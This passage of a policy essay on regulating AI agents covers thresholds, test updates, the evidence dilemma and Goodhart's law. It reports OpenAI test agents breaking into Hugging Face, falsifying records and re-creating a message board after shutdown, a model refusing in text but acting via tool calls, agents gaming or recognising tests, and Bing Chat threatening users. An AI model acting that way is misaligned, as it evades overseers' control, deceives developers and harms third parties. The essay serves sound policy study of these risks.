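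These laws cover some behaviour that only agents are capable of, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading a developer's control. How much they cover depends on their wording. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would not meet New York's definition of a loss-of-control incident, which requires death or bodily injury. It might qualify under a separate heading for models that deceive their developers, since some agents falsified their records. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes any loss of control of a model, so it would probably cover the attack.

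*Mind the GAP*, a study cited by Koch and Wellbrock, found that a model may refuse a harmful request in text but still carry it out through a tool call. A regulator that relied on tests of a model's written answers could therefore approve an agent that refuses to explain how to make a fraudulent transfer but makes one when asked.

The EU's duties for high-risk systems raise a different problem because they depend on a system's intended purpose. A loan-scoring program has one purpose, but an office agent might both draft emails and rank job applicants. Its developer may not know that anyone uses it for hiring. Logs of agents' actions would help a regulator find such uses, if the employer keeps them.

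Some rules, such as a refund limit, have to work at the moment an agent acts, but others can apply before or after. A requirement to choose a trustworthy supplier applies before the agent runs, and an auditor can use logs to check afterwards whether the agent consulted the current returns policy. Koch and Wellbrock argue that rules software can't apply in time are often assigned to the wrong stage, and that forcing software to apply them anyway can stop an agent from doing useful work without making it much safer.

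### Updating tests without a new law

Legislatures can't rewrite a statute each time agents become too capable for a test, so most of these instruments let someone else choose the test. They differ in who chooses and how much else that person can change.

California's law contains no test methods, so developers can update theirs freely. The law's scope is harder to update. Goodwin reports that California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. The regulator could probably use this power to specify what a risk summary must contain, such as the scaffold, the number of runs and the interval around each result.

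The FRONTIER Act delegates the most. To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its benchmarks and methods, along with a plan for keeping them up to date, and it would lose the licence if technology made them obsolete. The Under Secretary would review the requirements for company frameworks every year. The computing and revenue thresholds would be reviewed every two years, but the Under Secretary could only raise them. If better training methods let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing than the law's threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

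In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also add to the benchmarks and indicators that identify high-risk models. The Act's criteria for identifying these models already include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so the Commission could give more weight to agents without new legislation.

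Changing a test can also change which agents a law covers. When METR moved to its larger test suite in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 per cent although the model had not changed. The same increase would take an agent from 30 hours to 46.5, so it would need a review under the hypothetical 40-hour law. A regulator that adopts a new suite should test the same agents on both the old and new suites, publish both sets of results, and then decide openly whether to move the threshold. Otherwise a technical update could tighten or loosen the law without anyone deciding to.

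Under the FRONTIER Act, a change to the coverage thresholds would take effect at least 180 days after it is published, which is long enough for agents' time horizons to roughly triple. A sensible compromise would be to give companies long notice of new duties but let regulators replace a broken test much faster.

### Common tests across countries

Developers sell the same models in many countries, so governments could save time by accepting each other's test results. The international network of AI institutes has begun preparing for this. Its members tested agents together in 2025, with Singapore leading the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK leading those for cyberattacks. They ran the tests to improve their methods, so the results do not rank models. In July 2026, the network completed its guidance on good evaluation practice.

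Running the same test in several laboratories shows how much a result depends on who ran it. If three institutes measured one agent's time horizon as 9, 12 and 20 hours, a regulator would know that any single institute's uncertainty interval might be too narrow. The institutes would first need to agree on the model version and test conditions, since a difference in either could explain the different results.

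Existing international standards help little with this. Koch and Wellbrock list five from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, on subjects such as risk management and impact assessment. These describe how an organisation should manage AI, so a company could follow all of them without knowing how often its refund agent makes mistakes.

Common tests also have limits. Governments may refuse to share tasks that involve weapons or cyberattacks, and a task that many laboratories hold is more likely to leak. Governments could still share scoring methods and run their private tasks on the same few public models to see whether the results roughly agree. Common tests wouldn't remove disagreements about thresholds. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but outside all the US laws described here.

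Under New York's law, the state can designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows those rules meets the state's incident-reporting duty by sending the state copies of its federal reports. Regulators could recognise test results in a similar way, accepting those of a foreign institute if it used an agreed method and supplied its records.

### Matching evidence to decisions

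The same evidence can be enough for one decision and nearly worthless for another.

| Decision | Most useful evidence | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models a regulator should examine first | Benchmark rankings and capability indices | How dangerous any of them is |
| Whether an agent needs extra precautions before release | Confirmed examples of a dangerous ability, time horizons with their intervals, and uplift studies | What people will manage after years of practice and with better tools |
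| Whether a company can stop approving each action | Repeated runs on a random sample of its own cases, plus rare and dangerous ones | What happens when the customers, the model or the scaffold change |
| How many requests one reviewer may handle | Experiments with planted errors at a realistic rate | Whether reviewers stay as careful after months on the job |
| Whether to keep an agent in service | Logs, complaints, incident reports and monthly reruns of saved cases | Errors that nobody noticed or recorded |
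| Whether a developer kept its promises | An audit with access to internal records | Whether the promises were adequate |
| Whether to suspend a model after an incident | Complete transcripts, and an outside investigation if there is time | How the model would behave in different circumstances |
| Whether to keep, change or repeal a rule | Outcomes before and after it took effect, compared with similar companies it didn't cover | Whether the result will hold for newer agents |

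## Whether rules should wait for the evidence

Regulators often have to decide before the most useful evidence exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report, whose advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, doesn't recommend which risk to take. A United Nations scientific panel described the same problem in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel said that governments need evidence to act well, but that the chance to act may pass before the evidence becomes clear.

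### Three answers to the dilemma

Partnership on AI wants governments to gather evidence, for instance through sandboxes and testbeds, before they write prescriptive rules. It sees the main challenge as governing agents while their impacts are uncertain, and working out what evidence governments will need when they have to act decisively. In September 2025 it argued that reliability and security problems had slowed the adoption of agents, giving policymakers time to prepare. Much of that time has gone, since millions of people now use agents such as Codex every week.

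The best argument for waiting is that a rule can outlive the technology its drafters had in mind, a risk Tabassi and colleagues see in definitions based on today's agents. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, for example, required a person to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on the road. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines, but the requirement also covered the first light motor cars until Parliament exempted them in 1896.

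Other researchers want policy to produce the evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. The group has since proposed that governments speed up the collection of evidence by encouraging testing before release, making large developers disclose more about their safety practices, and tracking harm after release. Governments would also give outside researchers a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who follow agreed rules and report flaws responsibly. Researchers need this because testing a model's safeguards often involves getting around them, which developers' terms of service usually forbid.

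*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that too high a standard of proof favours inaction and makes evidence harder to get. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how developers do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. The paper says that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but treats it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules reduce the uncertainty.

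They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government AI institute. California, New York and Illinois have since added some of the others for large developers.

California moved towards process rules after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had chapters on transparency and the reporting of harmful events, and SB 53, which Newsom signed later that year, mostly requires disclosure.

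Bommasani's group and Casper and colleagues now largely agree on disclosure. Partnership on AI also supports monitoring, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what should be mandatory. In a voluntary sandbox, a regulator sees only the systems that companies choose to bring.

The case for waiting also depends on how easily a government can undo a rule. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that payment agents will cause $100 million a year in losses that a rule would prevent. The rule would cost banks $10 million a year, and a study could determine within a year whether the losses will occur.

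| Choice | Expected cost of acting before the study is finished |
|---|---|
| Wait for the study | $20 million in losses |
| Adopt a rule that expires after a year unless the study supports it | $10 million in compliance |
| Adopt a rule that will stay in force for ten years even if the study finds it pointless | $82 million in compliance |

The last figure is $10 million for the first year plus an 80 per cent chance of nine unnecessary years at $10 million each. An expiry date therefore addresses most of the concern about entrenchment, as long as legislators let the rule expire. The example also assumes the study takes place, but the companies with the necessary data may have little reason to help.

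### Who has the evidence, and who supplies it

Casper and colleagues give Microsoft's Bing Chat as an example of evidence that was never made public. In February 2023, users found that this web assistant sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind them. Such a report could have helped other researchers.

Companies can also have legal reasons not to record dangers. Casper and colleagues cite advice warning businesses not to mention them in documents an opposing lawyer might obtain, and a case that Ford lost partly because of such records. A company that investigates a danger can therefore be worse off in court than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues want to reverse this incentive by requiring the records and letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.

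Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it can't show that people who ask for more evidence about AI are wrong. Casper and colleagues describe these people as a diverse group. They also complain that a 2024 article by Bommasani and co-authors did not disclose five co-authors' ties to companies. Bommasani's group has since listed such ties.

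*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal consultations related to AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone, by swamping them with technical information.

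But a count of citations can't show what a company left out. If the organisations with the most data about AI cite the least evidence, they may have less to add to the published research or may be withholding their best evidence. Regulators may also do little with the evidence they receive. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

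### Governing without good measurements

Tabassi and colleagues write at the start of their brief that "we cannot govern what we cannot measure." Governments have often regulated things they could not measure, with mixed results. In 1838 the US Congress responded to exploding steamboat boilers by having courts presume that an owner had been negligent if a boiler burst and hurt someone, unless the owner proved otherwise. Courts could apply this rule without any way to measure how safe a boiler had been. The same law required inspections but gave inspectors no standard to apply, and boilers kept exploding. In 1852 Congress added pressure tests and licences for engineers.

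Governments also acted on the ozone layer before anyone had measured serious damage. In 1974 chemists predicted that CFCs, gases used in spray cans, would destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who say the prediction led people to check for damage.

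Reporting schemes can start early too. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own near-misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA. Because reporting is voluntary, investigators can't tell from the number of reports how often near-misses happen, but they can learn from each report how an accident might occur.

The claim that governing requires measuring is too strong, because different rules need different measurements. A $100 limit on refunds requires only the amount of each refund. Liability requires measuring the loss after it has happened. Only a rule that depends on how dangerous an agent is, such as a 40-hour time horizon threshold, requires a good measure of the danger in advance. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a government that measures nothing can't tell whether its rules work.

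Rules that need little measurement, such as liability, have their own weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues note that harm from AI can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that several companies may share responsibility for it. Liability also deters a company less when the possible damage far exceeds what it could pay.

Relying on a poor measure can be worse than admitting that no good one exists. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. At 95 per cent confidence, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 per cent. Even the 24 successful flights by all the shuttles before the disaster are consistent with a failure rate of almost 12 per cent.

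Some poor measures do harm because they measure the wrong thing. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the example of medical algorithms that predict costs instead of patients' outcomes. One such algorithm helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier, which made them less likely to get the extra care.

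The use of credit ratings in regulation may be the closest parallel to writing a test into law. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. Rating agencies had given top ratings to many mortgage securities that then lost much of their value. In 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on such ratings in their rules.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

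Even a good measurement has no effect if it doesn't reach someone who can act on it. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that this is what went wrong before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's security staff had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack and advised that the test did not need to stop. Later the agents disrupted the software service they were using for the board, and OpenAI took the service offline. The people leading that response didn't know about the board. They fixed the vulnerability they had found and tightened access. The test then resumed, and the agents set up a message board again. Researchers, security staff and infrastructure operators each saw a different part of the problem, such as odd behaviour, suspicious logins or a service fault.

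Singh objects to describing the agents as having "gone rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for the limits on what they could do. Singh also cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found in her study of the Challenger disaster that each decision to accept a technical problem made it easier to accept the next, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Repairing a service can have a similar effect, because staff may treat the repair as enough reason to continue.

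Singh proposes that OpenAI's safety team review the findings of both researchers and security staff before any restart, and have the power to refuse it. The company would also have to record its evidence and reasons. Outside investigators should be able to examine such decisions, which METR's agreement with OpenAI largely excluded.

Better detection might still have helped. OpenAI now uses a system to monitor models' written reasoning. It wasn't running at the time of the break-in, but OpenAI has since tested how it would have performed and says it would have given security staff over a day's warning. Staff had already dismissed one warning as not serious, though, so they might have dismissed another. A company could test how staff respond by planting a realistic warning during a drill and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the run. OpenAI says it is now clarifying who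 can stop and restart its tests.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies this to regulation, where a system could win approval with a high score on a saturated or gamed test but pose quite different risks from those the score suggests.

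*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites four versions of the problem that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified. All four could affect a rule for refund agents.

| Version | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck | If half the variation in scores is luck, an agent 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better |
| Extremal | The link between the measure and the goal breaks at extreme values | Refusing more doubtful claims prevents fraud, until the agent starts refusing honest customers |
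| Causal | Improving the measure doesn't improve what it stood for | Careful shops keep detailed logs, but forcing a careless shop to keep them doesn't make it careful |
| Adversarial | Someone exploits the measure | A developer trains its agent on the test cases |

One reply is to keep changing the test, as the organisers of Agents' Last Exam plan to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats any benchmark as only a temporary source of information. A regulator that changes its tests also has to limit how many times a developer can submit an agent. If an unsafe agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits it 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass.

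Another reply is to use several measures and require an agent to pass each one. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes separate gates, so that high accuracy can't make up for poor human control. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) likewise warns against averaging a serious weakness into a single risk score. An unsafe agent with a 10 per cent chance of passing each of three independent gates has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing all three. But a safe agent with a 95 per cent chance of passing each gate has a 14 per cent chance of failing at least one, so adding gates also means wrongly rejecting more agents. These figures assume the gates are independent, which they aren't if an agent can recognise all three as tests.

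Regulators can also check what happens outside the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. A similar check for agents might compare the test results of a bank's agent with customer complaints and a random sample of real refunds. This would require information that companies don't publish, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors to have secure access to such information.

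Outcome audits find problems only after an agent is in use, so they are a poor defence against a catastrophe that happens once. Companies could also make their outcomes look better by recording fewer complaints. Goodhart's law is therefore a strong argument against letting one fixed test decide whether a company can release an agent, but not against testing in general, because without tests a regulator would have to rely more on what developers say about their own products.

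### Facts, and who pays for mistakes

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate. They could test the fear of entrenchment by studying how often governments repeal technology rules that turn out to be unnecessary. They could also measure how much disclosure costs. Casper and colleagues expect it to cost little because leading developers have already promised many of the same steps. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that EU law requires regulators to keep the burden of a measure in proportion to its benefit, so the EU can't simply assume that the cost will be low. The benefit is also still unclear, as Bengio and colleagues consider the new transparency and reporting schemes too recent to judge.

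The probability of a catastrophe is also a factual matter, but research may not settle it soon. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of the risk from very advanced AI aren't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. Someone who accepts this still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Bommasani's group suggests agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular evidence, which people can do even if they disagree about when it will appear.

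Other disagreements are about who should bear the cost of a mistake. In the payment agent example, customers lose an expected $20 million if the government waits, while banks pay $10 million if it acts. Better data would make these figures more accurate, but even perfect figures couldn't show whether it is fair to make banks pay for a precaution that is probably unnecessary.

*Regulating AI* (2026) describes one answer, the precautionary principle, under which promoters of a technology must show that its benefits justify its spread. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reviews proposals that make developers prove compliance because they know more about their models than regulators do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on aviation, would make deployers responsible for showing that approved systems remain safe. All these approaches shift burdens away from the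 public, but delaying an agent also hurts the people it would have benefited. Small companies might find the burden of proof harder to meet than large ones.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* would require more evidence when errors are more severe or harder to reverse. A bank can correct a mistaken refund the next day, so a regulator could reasonably let the bank try an agent and monitor the results. A developer that releases a dangerous model's weights can't take them back, so the case for requiring evidence before release is stronger. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating what is uncertain, and revising the rules as more evidence arrives. This approach leaves open who bears the losses from errors in the meantime.

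While the study is under way, a legislature could require banks to reimburse customers for payment agents' errors. Banks would then have a reason to take precautions without waiting for a rule requiring them, because preventing the expected $20 million in losses would cost them $10 million.
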